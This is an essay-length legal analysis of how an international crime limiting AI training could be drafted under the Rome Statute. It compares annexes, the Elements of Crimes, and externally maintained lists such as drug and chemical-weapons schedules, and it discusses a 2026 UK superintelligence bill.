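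Some states also objected in 2017 that the new crimes were not yet part of customary law. Akande (2018), in *Customary International Law and the Addition of New War Crimes*, replies that the Statute does not require them to be, but he thinks states are right to care whether they are. Officials are normally immune from foreign courts for what they do in office, though there is a good argument that this immunity does not cover crimes under customary law. A general who used biological weapons could therefore probably not claim immunity, but the head of a government AI laboratory in a non-member state could, because training AI is not a crime under customary law.

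### Whether "poisonous gases" covers modern chemical weapons

The Statute does not mention chemical weapons, so lawyers disagree about whether the older words on poison and gas include them. This leaves it unclear whether a commander commits a war crime by using chemical weapons only against enemy soldiers. Everyone accepts that gassing civilians is a crime, because any deliberate attack on civilians is.

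Akande argued in 2013 that the Rome Statute's clause on gases covers chemical weapons. Its wording comes from the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which states wrote to cover such weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses the term "toxic chemicals" instead, but the Oxford English Dictionary defines "toxic" as poisonous. He also found it difficult to see what the clause could mean if it excluded chemical weapons. A declaration that the Case Matrix Network reproduces supports his reading of the Protocol, since it includes solid and liquid agents as well as gases, "regardless of any technical developments". Akande took the same position before the international chemical weapons organisation in January 2016, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *Professor Dapo Akande addresses the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2016).

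The law professor Kevin Jon Heller disagreed. In *Syria, Chemical Weapons, and the Incoherence of the VCLT* (Opinio Juris, 2013), he conceded that Akande had applied the Vienna Convention correctly, but concluded that the Convention's approach was incoherent. States had deliberately removed chemical weapons from the draft, so a court that put them back would bind those states to something they had refused. Heller suggested that the Convention itself could prevent this result, because Article 31(4) gives a term a special meaning if the parties intended one, and he thought they had intended "poison" to exclude chemical weapons.

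The argument resumed in 2015, after reports that the Islamic State had used chemical weapons. Ralf Trapp, a disarmament expert, wrote that the Statute's wording squarely covers chlorine and mustard gas. Alex Whiting, a former prosecutor at the Court, agreed in Just Security's *The International Criminal Court, the Islamic State, and Chemical Weapons*. He argued that nobody can reconstruct what 120 states intended when they adopted the Statute, so its clear wording should prevail. He acknowledged that Belgium's attempt to add chemical weapons suggests some states thought the Statute did not yet cover them.

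In *The Rome Statute Does Not Criminalise Chemical and Biological Weapons*, published on Opinio Juris, Heller replied that the states' motives do not matter. All 120 knew that the proposal to name these weapons had failed, and his opponents could not cite one state that believed the weapons were covered anyway. He has some support from India, which complained at the end of the conference that the Statute did not ban the use of any weapon of mass destruction. Heller also warned that reading "poison" to include what negotiators had deliberately left out would deter the nuclear powers from joining, because judges might one day apply the term to radiation poisoning.

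If a commander fires chlorine at enemy soldiers, a judge can convict without any analogy, because chlorine is a poisonous gas. Even a judge who, like Van den Wyngaert, gives no weight to the treaty's purpose should accept this. Heller's argument requires "poisonous gases" to have a hidden meaning that excludes some of the best-known poisonous gases. Akande, Trapp and Whiting therefore have the better argument about chlorine and mustard gas. States refused to add a new, wider clause, but that did not narrow the old one, which they kept.

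Heller's position is stronger for newer substances. If the commander had used a spray that puts soldiers to sleep and rarely harms them, it would be doubtful whether the spray was "poisonous". A judge who was still in doubt after reading the negotiating records would have to acquit under Article 22(2).

No judge at the Court has settled the question. Syria has not joined the Statute, and Russia and China vetoed a referral in 2014, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Twelve Years On* recounts.

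The negotiating records matter most for someone drafting an AI annex. Each time states discuss an addition to a list and fail to agree, they create evidence for the defence. Suppose the annex limits "training", and states later vote down a proposal to include distillation. A judge might otherwise have read "training" to include distillation, but a company that distils a model can now argue, as Heller did, that states considered its conduct and chose not to prohibit it. The drafters could reduce this risk by stating in the article that proposals to change the annex do not affect its interpretation.

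### An annex for AI

A new article could prohibit training an AI system beyond the limits in an annex, and the annex could contain the FLOP limit, the rules for counting FLOP and the protocol for each test. This would satisfy the principle of legality well, because states would have adopted every word as criminal law and a developer could find all of it in one published text before starting a training run. Judges would have to apply the annex because it would be part of the treaty.

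The drawback is that each change to the annex would be a treaty amendment, which generally binds only the states that accept it. Almost nine years passed between Belgium's draft annex of February 2009 and the amendments of December 2017. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year over that time, the largest lawful run at the end would produce the same ability as a run more than 400 times as large at the start.

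Drafters should be careful about copying the conditions of the weapons clause. If the article covered only systems that were both listed in the annex and "of a nature to" endanger humanity, a defendant could argue at trial that their model was harmless. This would protect people who had built something safe, but it would also make judges decide the question that the numerical limit was supposed to settle.

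#### What a comprehensive prohibition would require

The Statute does not define "comprehensive prohibition". The phrase could mean a ban that covers every kind of conduct, from development to use, or a ban that nearly all states have accepted. The nuclear weapons treaty that a United Nations conference adopted in July 2017 is comprehensive only in the first sense. It bans making, possessing and using the weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

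No treaty bans any kind of AI development, so an AI system would fail this condition today on either reading. It might still fail if states adopted MIRI's draft treaty, because the treaty lets officials exempt some activities from its limits, and a defence lawyer could argue that a ban with exemptions is not comprehensive. If only the United States, China and a few allies had signed, the lawyer could also argue that most of the world had not accepted the ban. European and Californian law would not help the prosecutor, because both allow models of any size.

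A judge who could not resolve the ambiguity would have to choose the reading that favours the accused, which might require both kinds of breadth. An AI article should therefore replace the phrase with a test a court can apply, such as whether at least 100 states have ratified a named treaty that prohibits the activity.

The drafters could also drop the condition of a prior treaty. It assured states in 1998 that the Court would not get ahead of disarmament law, but a state that accepts an amendment on AI has already agreed to the prohibition. Keeping some version of the condition would have a practical benefit, because a prior treaty would probably bring inspections and national permits, and a developer who deals with inspectors every month is unlikely to be surprised by the limit. Without such a treaty, officials might not examine a company's training runs until a prosecutor investigates.

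#### A faster procedure for one annex

States could give the new annex its own procedure for changes. The weapons clause expressly requires a full amendment, but a new article could set a different rule, such as letting the Assembly change the annex by a two-thirds vote. A state that accepted the article would consent in advance to later changes, much as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention do for that treaty's schedules of chemicals. Article 22 would not prevent this as long as each change took effect before the conduct being prosecuted.

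The history of the weapons clause suggests this would be hard to negotiate. The draft of 10 July 1998 referred only to a "determination" by the Assembly, which may have meant something quicker than an amendment, but the final text requires an amendment. The United States, which had asked for tighter control over additions, never joined the Statute. But member states were just as protective of their consent in 2017, when they insisted that each could accept one of the three new crimes and refuse the others.

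In many countries only parliament can create a crime, which is a good reason to object to a fast procedure for amending the annex. Under such a procedure, government delegates could make an engineer's work criminal by a vote in The Hague. A parliament that ratified the article would have approved the procedure but not seen the limits added later.

States could meet this objection by fixing a range in the article. The article might set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP and allow the Assembly to lower it to as little as 10²³. Parliaments accepting the article, and developers subject to it, would then know the strictest limit the Assembly could set. The range would not last long, though. If the computation needed for a given ability halves each year, lowering the limit tenfold makes up for a little over three years of progress. If it falls sixfold each year, the Assembly would reach the bottom of the range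 in about fifteen months, and would then need an ordinary amendment to go lower.

The counting rules would be easier to leave to a fast procedure than the limit itself. Parliaments are unlikely to have strong views on how to convert 16-bit operations, and a rule for a training method that the original negotiators did not foresee may be urgent. But a new counting rule can change who is guilty as much as a new limit can. If the Assembly decided to include the computation that trained a teacher model, a company with a student model at a third of the limit could be prohibited from carrying out its next run. The article would have to apply the same range to both kinds of change, for example by forbidding any new counting rule that more than doubles the total for an existing method.

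## Putting technical detail in the Elements of Crimes

The ICC Assembly of States Parties can change the Elements of Crimes, its list of what a prosecutor must prove, without the national ratifications that an annex would need. When it created the three new weapons crimes in 2017, it made the amendments to the Statute subject to ratification but adopted the matching Elements by its own decision. Those Elements include a footnote that defines permanent blindness as "irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision". A FLOP limit in the Elements might be just as easy to update, but judges disagree about whether they have to follow the Elements.

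### How Article 9 works

Under Article 9 of the Statute, in the International Criminal Court's consolidated text, any member state, the Prosecutor, or the judges acting by an absolute majority may propose a change to the Elements. Adopting a change requires the votes of two-thirds of all the Assembly's members. In an Assembly of 120 states, 80 would have to vote in favour even if only 90 attended.

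Nobody knows how fast this procedure would be for a crime that already exists. The Assembly adopted the original Elements in September 2002, four years after the Statute was adopted, and the additions of 2010 and 2017 accompanied changes to the Statute.

The Elements "shall assist the Court" in interpreting and applying the crimes, and they must be consistent with the Statute. Article 9 lists the crimes by article number, so states had to add a reference to Article 8 bis when they defined aggression in 2010. They would have to do the same for an AI crime if it had its own article.

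Article 9 makes the Elements an aid to judges, but Article 21, which ranks the sources of law that the Court uses, seems to give them more force. Under Article 21, judges "shall apply" the Elements "in the first place", together with the Statute and the Rules of Procedure and Evidence, and turn to other treaties and general principles of law only afterwards.

### What the Elements add to a crime

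The ICC's *Elements of Crimes* mostly breaks each crime down into a numbered list, but some entries contain details that the Statute lacks.

Forcibly transferring children from one group to another is a form of genocide. The Statute does not give an age limit, but the Elements require the children to be under 18. The Case Matrix Network notes that the Genocide Convention doesn't define children either, but that the Convention on the Rights of the Child uses the same age. The drafters of the Elements therefore used an age that was already in international law.

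The entry on pillage narrows the crime by requiring the prosecutor to prove that the accused meant to take the property "for private or personal use". A commander who seizes trucks because the army urgently needs them is therefore not guilty of pillage. The entry on poisonous gases requires a gas that causes death or serious damage to health "in the ordinary course of events". Chlorine meets that test, but a spray that puts soldiers to sleep and rarely harms them probably does not. The Elements thus help to settle a case that the Statute's words leave in doubt.

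For genocide, the Elements add a requirement to the Statute's definition. The Statute defines the crime as killing, or certain other acts, with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. Under the Elements, the act must also belong to "a manifest pattern of similar conduct" against the group, unless the act could itself destroy the group. A man acting alone who kills one person in the hope of wiping out an entire people would not meet this requirement. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, which used the same definition without the Elements, had held that a single killing with that intent was enough.

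### The Al Bashir decision

In March 2009, three pre-trial judges decided whether to issue an arrest warrant for Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, over attacks on the Fur, Masalit and Zaghawa peoples in Darfur. The ICC (2009) majority held that judges must apply the Elements unless they find an "irreconcilable contradiction" with the Statute, in which case the Statute prevails. It relied on Article 21 and on the principle of legality, reasoning that the Elements exist to give certainty in advance about what each crime covers, and that judges would undermine this certainty if they could ignore the Elements whenever they liked. The majority found no such contradiction between the Statute and the Elements for genocide.

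Judge Anita Ušacka disagreed. She wrote that only the Statute defines the crimes, so Article 22(2), which protects "the definition of a crime", was no reason to apply an extra requirement from the Elements. She cited an account of the negotiations according to which binding Elements never had majority support and delegations accepted the Elements only because Article 9 made them an aid. She did not decide whether the requirement was consistent with the Statute, because the attacks in Darfur clearly formed a pattern anyway.

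In *The Crime of Genocide and Contextual Elements*, Kress (2009) thought the majority was right to treat the requirement as a clarification. He found no sign that the drafters of the 1948 Genocide Convention had seriously meant to cover acts that posed no real danger to a group, and he read the Elements as evidence of what states agree the crime means. But he criticised the majority for turning the "pattern" into a "concrete threat" to the group's existence, which suggests too high a standard. He also accepted Ušacka's point that Article 22(2) alone cannot settle the matter, because its rule on doubt applies only when a definition is ambiguous.

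The best objection to requiring a wider campaign is that the acts listed in the Statute's definition do not mention one. Kress conceded that this is hard to refute if the requirement is added to those acts. He therefore based it on the word "intent", arguing that one person cannot realistically intend to destroy a people by a single killing unless others are doing the same. Appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal had rejected the requirement in 2004 because they thought it did not reflect customary law. Drafters can follow Kress's approach, because an Element is much easier to defend if it explains a word already in the Statute.

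The majority left genocide out of the warrant because it found too little evidence of intent. In February 2010 the appeal judges reversed that finding, ruling that the pre-trial judges had used the wrong standard of proof (ICC, 2010), and a warrant for genocide followed in July. The reversal did not depend on the Elements. Schabas reports that Judge Herrera Carbuccia, dissenting in the Ruto case in 2016, wrote that judges must interpret the Elements consistently with the Statute and with human rights. Her statement is compatible with the Elements being either binding or non-binding.

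The Al Bashir test is a fairly weak precedent. Two of the three judges adopted it at the warrant stage, and the outcome of the ruling did not depend on it. The test is also easier to accept for an Element that protects the accused, as the genocide Element does, than for one that exposes more people to prison.

### Elements that widen a crime

At least one Element exposes more people to prison than the Statute alone would. Enlisting children under 15 is a war crime. Article 30 of the Statute requires the accused to know the relevant facts "unless otherwise provided", but the Elements require only that the accused "knew or should have known" the child's age. Opinio Juris' *The ICC, Lubanga, and the Tricky Mens Rea of Conscripting Child Soldiers* (2007) pointed out that this negligence standard appears in the Elements but not in the Statute. The pre-trial judges in the Katanga case still applied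 it, according to the Case Matrix Network.

The Elements apply the same standard to genocide by transferring children. The Case Matrix Network calls this "a deliberate deviation" from Article 30 and quotes a commentator who explains that people who move others in such circumstances should have to check whether they are moving children.

This is the best precedent for widening a crime through the Elements, but it is narrower than it looks. Article 30 allows for exceptions, and a lawyer can argue that the Elements are one of the places that may provide them, but Article 22 allows no exceptions for the definition of a crime. The general introduction to the Elements also describes the exceptions to Article 30 as "based on the Statute", which suggests that the drafters did not think the Elements could create one by themselves. This matters for AI because an exact limit lets executives say that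 nobody told them how many FLOP the run would take. A standard covering anyone who "should have known" could remove that excuse, but drafters who want one should put it in the article rather than the Elements.

Under Article 22, an Element that narrows a crime is easier to defend than one that widens it. If judges wrongly apply a narrowing Element, someone the Statute would have punished goes free, a risk that Article 22 already allows whenever a definition is ambiguous. Wrongly applying a widening Element sends someone to prison for conduct that no state ratified as a crime. States that ratify an article have agreed to punish everyone it covers, so they can hardly complain if the Court punishes fewer people, unless the Assembly narrows the crime so far that nothing remains of it.

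An Element explains a crime, rather than extending it, if a judge could have convicted the same person on the article's words alone, without reasoning by analogy. For AI, this test gives different results for a counting rule, a numerical limit and a new prohibited capability.

### A counting rule for FLOP

Suppose the article prohibits training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the Elements include a rule that each floating-point operation counts once, whatever the number format. This rule only explains the crime, because the article already uses FLOP as its unit, a judge would have to count them somehow, and counting each operation once is the ordinary method.

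Rules that exclude some computation from the total are safer still. The Assembly could leave out failed runs that contributed nothing to the final model. It could also require that the accused personally added at least 10²³ FLOP, which would protect a student who adjusts a copy of a large model.

By contrast, a rule that counts the computation used to generate synthetic data would extend the crime, even though it appears only to clarify how to measure training. Suppose a company uses 4 × 10²³ FLOP to generate text and 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model on it. A judge who read "training" strictly would count only the second figure, which is within the limit. If the Elements included the computation for generating the text, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which exceeds the limit, and the same engineers would be guilty.

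A prosecutor could answer that the rule gives fair warning, since the company could read it before starting the run. The Al Bashir majority valued the Elements for this kind of certainty, and its test applies equally to Elements that help or hurt the accused. Counting text that a company generates in order to train on it hardly creates an irreconcilable contradiction with the word "training". Two of the three Al Bashir judges might therefore have accepted the rule.

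The prosecutor has a better argument on distillation, because the article's own words arguably include the computation that trained the teacher model. Under the Katanga method, judges could use an Element to help decide whether they do before Article 22(2) applies. On Ušacka's view, the ambiguity is in the Statute, and a document that only assists the judges should not resolve it against the accused. Drafters can avoid this dispute by putting every rule that adds computation to the total in the article or its annex, and using the Elements for rules that subtract it.

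### A number for "large-scale training"

An article that prohibited only "large-scale training" would be easy to negotiate, and the Assembly could set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP in the Elements. The best argument for doing so is that the Statute used the word "children" without giving an age, and the Elements set the age at 18. This would also be better for developers than waiting for a judge to decide what "large-scale" means.

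But the word "children" already limited the possible age cutoff to a range of a few years, and a widely accepted treaty had set one. For AI, the figures in existing laws and drafts run from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP, a ten-thousand-fold range. A state that ratified the words "large-scale training" would have agreed to almost nothing about who goes to prison. The Assembly would decide that by voting on a number, and so would create most of the crime.

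The accused could also plausibly argue that a run just over 10²⁴ FLOP is not large, because the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, about a hundred times its size. A prosecutor could reply that such a run would keep about 1,600 H100 chips busy for a week, which most people would call large. If the judges were left in doubt, the verdict would depend on whether they thought the Elements could settle the question.

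The defence would get stronger every year, because the amount of computation engineers consider "large-scale" would keep rising while the Assembly was under pressure to lower the limit. Eventually the Elements might apply the term "large-scale" to a run that everyone in the industry considered small, and even the Al Bashir majority might see an irreconcilable contradiction between the Elements and the Statute.

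States could still put the compute limit in the Elements if the article made them binding and set a floor. The article might prohibit training "above the limit stated in the Elements of Crimes, which shall not be lower than 10²³ FLOP". The Assembly could start at 10²⁵ FLOP and lower the limit by a two-thirds vote. As with a range for an annex, parliaments would have ratified the strictest version of the crime, but states would not have to negotiate a new amendment procedure because Article 9 already provides one. This hundredfold range would last between about two and a half and six and a half years, twice as long as the tenfold range for an annex.

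The article must expressly refer to the Elements. Suppose it prohibited every training run above 10²³ FLOP without mentioning them, and the Elements added that prosecutors must prove more than 10²⁵. A developer who relied on the Elements might train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP. A judge who thought that only the Statute defines crimes could disregard the Elements and convict the developer.

### A new prohibited capability

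Suppose the article prohibits running an AI system that can attack computer networks or design biological weapons, and the Assembly later uses the Elements to add systems that can automate AI research. No judge could have convicted someone of running such a system under the article alone, because automating research is neither of the two listed abilities. The Assembly would be creating a new crime, and the addition would violate Article 9, which requires the Elements to be consistent with the Statute.

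The Elements already contain a precedent against using them for technical detail. The entry for weapons listed in the annex is only a one-sentence note, in brackets, that states will have to draft the elements once the annex names weapons. The drafters could have named biological weapons there, since a treaty had banned them for decades, but they waited for an amendment to the Statute.

In a footnote to the Elements' entry on genocide by causing "serious bodily or mental harm", the Assembly explained that such harm may include torture and rape, which the Statute's definition of genocide does not mention. A defender of adding technical detail to the Elements could cite this footnote, but torture and rape cause serious harm on any ordinary reading of the phrase, so a judge could have convicted without it. An AI equivalent would be an Element explaining that the ability to "attack computer networks"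 includes finding an unknown flaw in a bank's software and writing the code to exploit it.

The argument would be more evenly balanced if the article ended with an open clause, such as "or any other capability of similar danger". The Elements could then name automated research as an example, which would give developers more warning than the clause alone. Judges would still have to decide whether the example fitted the clause. Hacking and weapons design harm people directly, while automated research is dangerous mainly because of the systems it might produce, so the defence could fairly argue that the Assembly had added a different kind of danger.

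## Pointing to a list kept outside the Rome Statute

An annex or the Elements of Crimes would leave every technical detail to the Assembly of States Parties. The article could instead refer to a list kept by another body, for example by banning anyone from running an AI system with a capability listed by a treaty commission or a panel of experts. Specialists could then update the list without waiting for the Assembly, but they would also change what people can be imprisoned for.

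The Rome Statute already refers to outside texts. Its first group of war crimes consists of grave breaches of the 1949 Geneva Conventions, and an act of aggression must violate the Charter of the United Nations. Those texts rarely change. Lawyers call a reference *static* if it covers a text as it stood on a certain date, and *ambulatory* if it also takes in later changes. The Statute would need an ambulatory reference to keep up with changes to an AI list. States have been wary of much smaller steps, as the failure of Belgium's 2009 amendments on weapons showed.

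### Drug schedules

The United Nations drug treaties have relied on changing lists for more than sixty years. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 sorts drugs into four schedules, each with its own controls. A government or the World Health Organization (WHO) can propose a change. WHO experts then assess whether the substance is as harmful and as open to abuse as drugs already on the list, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs votes on their recommendation. The UN's Economic and Social Council elects the Commission's 53 member states, which decide by a simple majority of those voting. The decision binds each party on the day its government receives notice. A party that disagrees has 90 days to ask the Council for a review, but the decision stays in force in the meantime.

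An outside list can be updated quickly. WHO experts reviewed the opioid carfentanil in November 2017, and the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs added it to the list of internationally controlled drugs in March 2018.

A 1971 convention covers other substances, such as LSD and amphetamines. Adding a substance requires the votes of two-thirds of the Commission's members, or 36 states, and the change takes effect after 180 days. A 1988 convention sets the same majority and delay for adding precursor chemicals, which traffickers use to make drugs.

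None of these treaties itself imposes criminal penalties on individuals. The 1961 convention requires each party to make trafficking a punishable offence, within the limits of its constitution, and leaves it to national law to define the offence. If a country had not yet added carfentanil to its own list in April 2018, a dealer there could not be convicted under a law that covered only the drugs on that list, whatever the Commission had decided. A national lawmaker therefore acts between the Commission's vote and any prison sentence. The International Criminal Court would have no such step, so a change to the list would apply directly to the accused.

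Drug lists also have a weakness, because chemists alter a banned molecule slightly and sell the new one until it is listed. Congress responded in 1986 by extending American drug law to substances "substantially similar" to certain listed ones. A list of AI capabilities would face the same evasion, but a similarity clause would give developers as little warning of what is prohibited as the phrase "similar capability" would in the Statute itself.

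### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals in three schedules. Any member can propose a change to the schedules, which the treaty's Executive Council examines. If the Council recommends the change and no member objects within 90 days, it passes. If a member objects, all the members decide at their next conference, by a two-thirds majority if they cannot reach consensus. The change normally takes effect 180 days after members receive notice of its approval.

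Members first used this procedure for the Novichok nerve agents, after the poisoning of a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made one proposal and Russia made another. Members adopted both by consensus in November 2019, and the changes took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack.

The attack was illegal all along because the Convention's ban does not depend on the schedules. The ban covers any toxic chemical unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medical research, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The schedules mainly determine which chemicals governments must declare and inspectors may check, so omitting a chemical weakens inspection.

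National law again creates the offence, and a ban this broad can cover too much. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors charged a woman under the American law that implements the Convention. She had put irritant chemicals on the door handles and mailbox of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly indicated that the law should reach such a local crime.

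For general AI models, a purpose test would fail much as the wording on blinding lasers would, because a company can claim that almost any ability serves the purpose of "general assistance". The test would be more useful for specialised systems, since designing cancer drugs, for example, does not require the ability to break into computer networks.

### Terrorist financing

The Terrorist Financing Convention of 1999 defines its offence partly by reference to other treaties. Under Article 2, a person commits an offence by deliberately providing or collecting money, intending or knowing that someone will use it for an act that is an offence under any of the nine treaties listed in the annex. These treaties cover subjects such as hijacking, hostage-taking and bombings. The Convention also covers money for other acts intended to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population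 or put pressure on a government.

A state that has not joined one of the nine treaties in the annex may declare that the annex applies to it without that treaty. Members can add a treaty only if it is open to all states, is in force and has at least 22 members as parties. A proposed addition passes unless a third of the members object within 180 days, but it takes effect only once 22 states have ratified it, and it binds only those that ratify. The Convention also requires each member to make the offence a crime under its own law.

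This reference is safer than one to a technical list, because each entry it points to is a treaty that defines a crime. An AI article could use the same approach only after states had defined AI offences in other treaties.

| List | Who decides | Majority | When a change takes effect | States that opposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 drug schedules | Commission on Narcotic Drugs | More than half of those voting | On receipt of notice | Bound |
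| 1971 drug schedules | Same Commission | Two-thirds of its members | After 180 days | Bound, but may opt out of some controls |
| 1988 precursor tables | Same Commission | Two-thirds of its members | After 180 days | Bound |
| Chemical weapons schedules | Treaty members | No objection, or two-thirds at a conference | Normally after 180 days | Bound |
| Terrorist financing annex | Treaty members | Passes unless a third object | 30 days after 22 ratifications | Not bound |

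### What courts have required

National courts have had to decide how much of a crime's definition a legislature may leave to another text. The European Court of Human Rights gave its most direct answer in a 2020 advisory opinion requested by Armenia's Constitutional Court.

The case concerned Robert Kocharyan, a former president of Armenia. Prosecutors charged him with overthrowing the constitutional order after ten people died in protests over the 2008 election. The newspaper Aravot (2020) reported that the offence, in Article 300.1 of the criminal code, referred to the opening articles of the constitution. The Armenian judges asked whether a criminal law could be certain and foreseeable if it depended on a text as abstract as a constitution.

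The European judges accepted the technique. They surveyed 41 states and found that all but two used it, according to Vogiatzis (2021), in *The Second Advisory Opinion by the Strasbourg Court under Protocol 16*. But they held that the criminal provision and the text it refers to, "taken together", must let people foresee what could make them criminally liable, with legal advice if necessary. They thought this was most effectively done by making the reference explicit and setting out the elements of the offence in the criminal provision itself. They also held that the outside text may not extend the crime beyond the criminal provision.

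Strasbourg Observers' *Advisory Opinion No. 2* (2020) criticises the opinion for calling this "the most effective way" without explaining what other ways might be lawful, and for leaving the national court to work out the rest. The opinion supports criminal law by reference in general, but it was not binding, and in March 2021 the Armenian court declared Article 300.1, the offence that prompted the opinion, unconstitutional. The trial judge then dropped the charge.

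Two decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court show where the limit might lie. The first, in 2016, concerned a statute that set a penalty of up to a year in prison for breaking European Union rules on beef labelling, but only those rules that a ministry picked out by regulation. A Berlin court objected that the ministry, not parliament, was deciding what was criminal. The Constitutional Court agreed and struck the provision down because nobody could tell from the statute which breaches were crimes.

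In 2020 the same court upheld a similar provision in the German code on food and animal feed, which carried up to three years in prison. The objection was the same, and a ministry again chose which European rules to enforce with criminal penalties. But it could choose only rules that matched, in content, prohibitions that parliament had already written into the code, so it could update the details of a crime but not create a new one.

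American judges allow more delegation. Daniel and Lyrissa Touby were convicted of making a stimulant called "Euphoria" after the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily listed it as a controlled drug. Listing a drug ordinarily took six to twelve months, so Congress had let the Attorney General list one for a year, extendable by six months, when this was necessary "to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Toubys argued that Congress could not delegate the power to define crimes, and that the Attorney General could not pass it on to the agency.

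In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments. Congress normally has to give officials only an "intelligible principle" to follow. The judges left open whether criminal law requires more, because they thought this statute would meet a stricter test. It required the Attorney General to consider the pattern of abuse, its extent and the risk to public health, and to give 30 days' notice. Congress itself had decided what people may not do with a listed drug and set the penalties. Justice Thurgood Marshall added that the accused must be able to challenge the listing at their trial.

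Some American judges would now be stricter about such delegation. In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the Attorney General decide how its registration requirements applied to people convicted of sex offences before the law passed. Three justices dissented, arguing that Congress had let a prosecutor write the criminal law.

These rulings do not bind the International Criminal Court. But Article 21 of the Statute requires the Court's judges to apply the law consistently with internationally recognised human rights, so the European opinion would probably carry the most weight.

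Suppose the article prohibits running an AI system that can break into computer networks without human direction, and refers to an outside list of tests for that ability. The European and German judges would probably accept replacing an old test with a better one, but they would not accept adding a test of whether a system can automate AI research, because the article does not mention that ability. The American judges might accept even this addition if the article said what the body that updates the list had to consider first.

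### The British superintelligence bill

The campaign group ControlAI has proposed using changing lists in a criminal law on AI. It drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The group published the draft on 7 September 2026, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in the House of Commons the next day.

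The bill has little chance of becoming law. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government rejected it but was considering narrower national security measures. More than 70 members of the two Houses signed a letter supporting the bill. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, gave 13 November as the date for its second reading, the first full debate on a bill. The Commons spent that day on bills from individual members, starting with one on homes and planning (UK Parliament, *What's on*, 2026). Such bills rarely progress unless they are near the top of the list, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks Parliament's work.

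An MP can introduce a bill of this kind with only a title and a summary, so the draft is the main evidence of how its lists would work. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security "because of its capabilities" to neutralise or get round the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. The reported wording of the introduced bill is almost identical, though Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the phrase as "because of its capability". A judge would be unlikely to read the singular as requiring one ability that is dangerous by itself, though a defence lawyer might argue for that reading. Stan omits the word "Security" from the introduced bill's title, while Pinsent Masons includes it.

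#### What ministers could add

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* creates three lists of precursors and requires ministers to start each of them with particular entries.

| List | First entries | Effect of an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing capacity | Suppliers that ministers designate must keep records of their customers |
| Skills | Attacking computer networks, manipulating people, acquiring money, developing high-risk technology | Developers must take precautions, and deliberately improving the skill can be a crime |
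| Accelerants | Automated AI research and development | Deliberately pursuing the objective is a crime |

Ministers could add to all three lists by regulation. Both Houses would have to approve regulations adding a skill or accelerant, but normally could not amend them. Regulations adding a resource would become law unless either House voted against them, usually within 40 days.

The draft lets ministers list a skill only if people could reasonably regard improvement in it as a sign that superintelligence is closer. They can list a scientific or technological objective as an accelerant only if it would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. This could cover a lot of ordinary computer science. If ministers listed "more efficient training methods" as an accelerant, a university researcher who deliberately worked on them could face life imprisonment.

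Adding a new skill to the list could have the same result. The draft makes it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to intentionally engage in activities designed to facilitate the development of superintelligence. These include activities designed to produce a "material improvement" in a listed skill. If ministers added long-term planning, an engineer improving a model's ability to plan a construction project could be committing a crime. The draft explains what makes an improvement material, but only for the section on precautions.

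Ministers could also write the precautions, such as rules for filtering training data, without a vote of approval. Breaking these rules would carry a fine, but a breach connected to the risk of superintelligence could also establish that a developer was reckless, unless there was evidence to the contrary. Reckless development would carry up to life imprisonment. A rule that neither House had debated could help to prove the most serious crime in the bill. The International Criminal Court could not copy this provision on recklessness if the provision shifted the burden of proof to the accused.

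British drug law makes the bill look less unusual. Ministers can add a drug to the Misuse of Drugs Act after consulting an expert council, with the approval of both Houses. Supplying drugs in the most dangerous class carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. But each addition to the drug list names a substance or a defined chemical family, whereas "automated AI research" is an activity that the draft needs a page of definitions to explain.

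The German judges who struck down the beef-labelling provision would probably find the power to add accelerants too wide, because Parliament would have chosen only the first entry and set a broad test for the others. They might accept a power to clarify "attacking computer networks", because the draft describes that skill as gaining unauthorised access independently. The judges in *Touby* might accept both powers, although the draft does not limit additions to emergencies or give them an end date.

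Cross-references can also be wrong. The draft provides a fine for "an offence under section 13(7)", but section 13(7) requires the minister to review an assessment, and the offence is in section 13(9). A judge might correct an obvious error, but a strict reader could conclude that nobody is liable to the fine. An article that referred to a list in another treaty would carry the same risk every time somebody renumbered the list.

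### The argument for an outside list

The case for an outside list rests on four premises:

1. The list is written law.
2. Developers can find and read it.
3. They can foresee from the article and the list together what is criminal.
4. The body that changes the list has authority to make criminal law.

If all four are true, convicting someone under the list is compatible with legality. Each is open to an objection.

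**Written law.** A list is in writing, but the body that wrote it may not have adopted it as criminal law. A treaty commission might list automated AI research so that inspectors will visit the laboratories that do it. The delegates may choose a broad description because a mistaken inspection does little harm. If the Rome Statute refers to that list, the same description could send an engineer to prison, which the delegates never voted for. This is a good reason not to borrow an inspection list such as the chemical weapons schedules. It is a weaker objection to a separate list that a body adopts expressly for the crime, under a power that states gave it when they ratified the article.

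**Access.** Publishing a list online is easy, but parts of it may have to stay secret. The British draft lets inspectors test a system without the company watching, and restricts what ministers may publish, so that nobody can work out the test. Such secrecy is sensible for inspections, but a conviction based on such a test would be as unfair as one based on secret test questions. A technical standard available only for a fee raises a similar problem.

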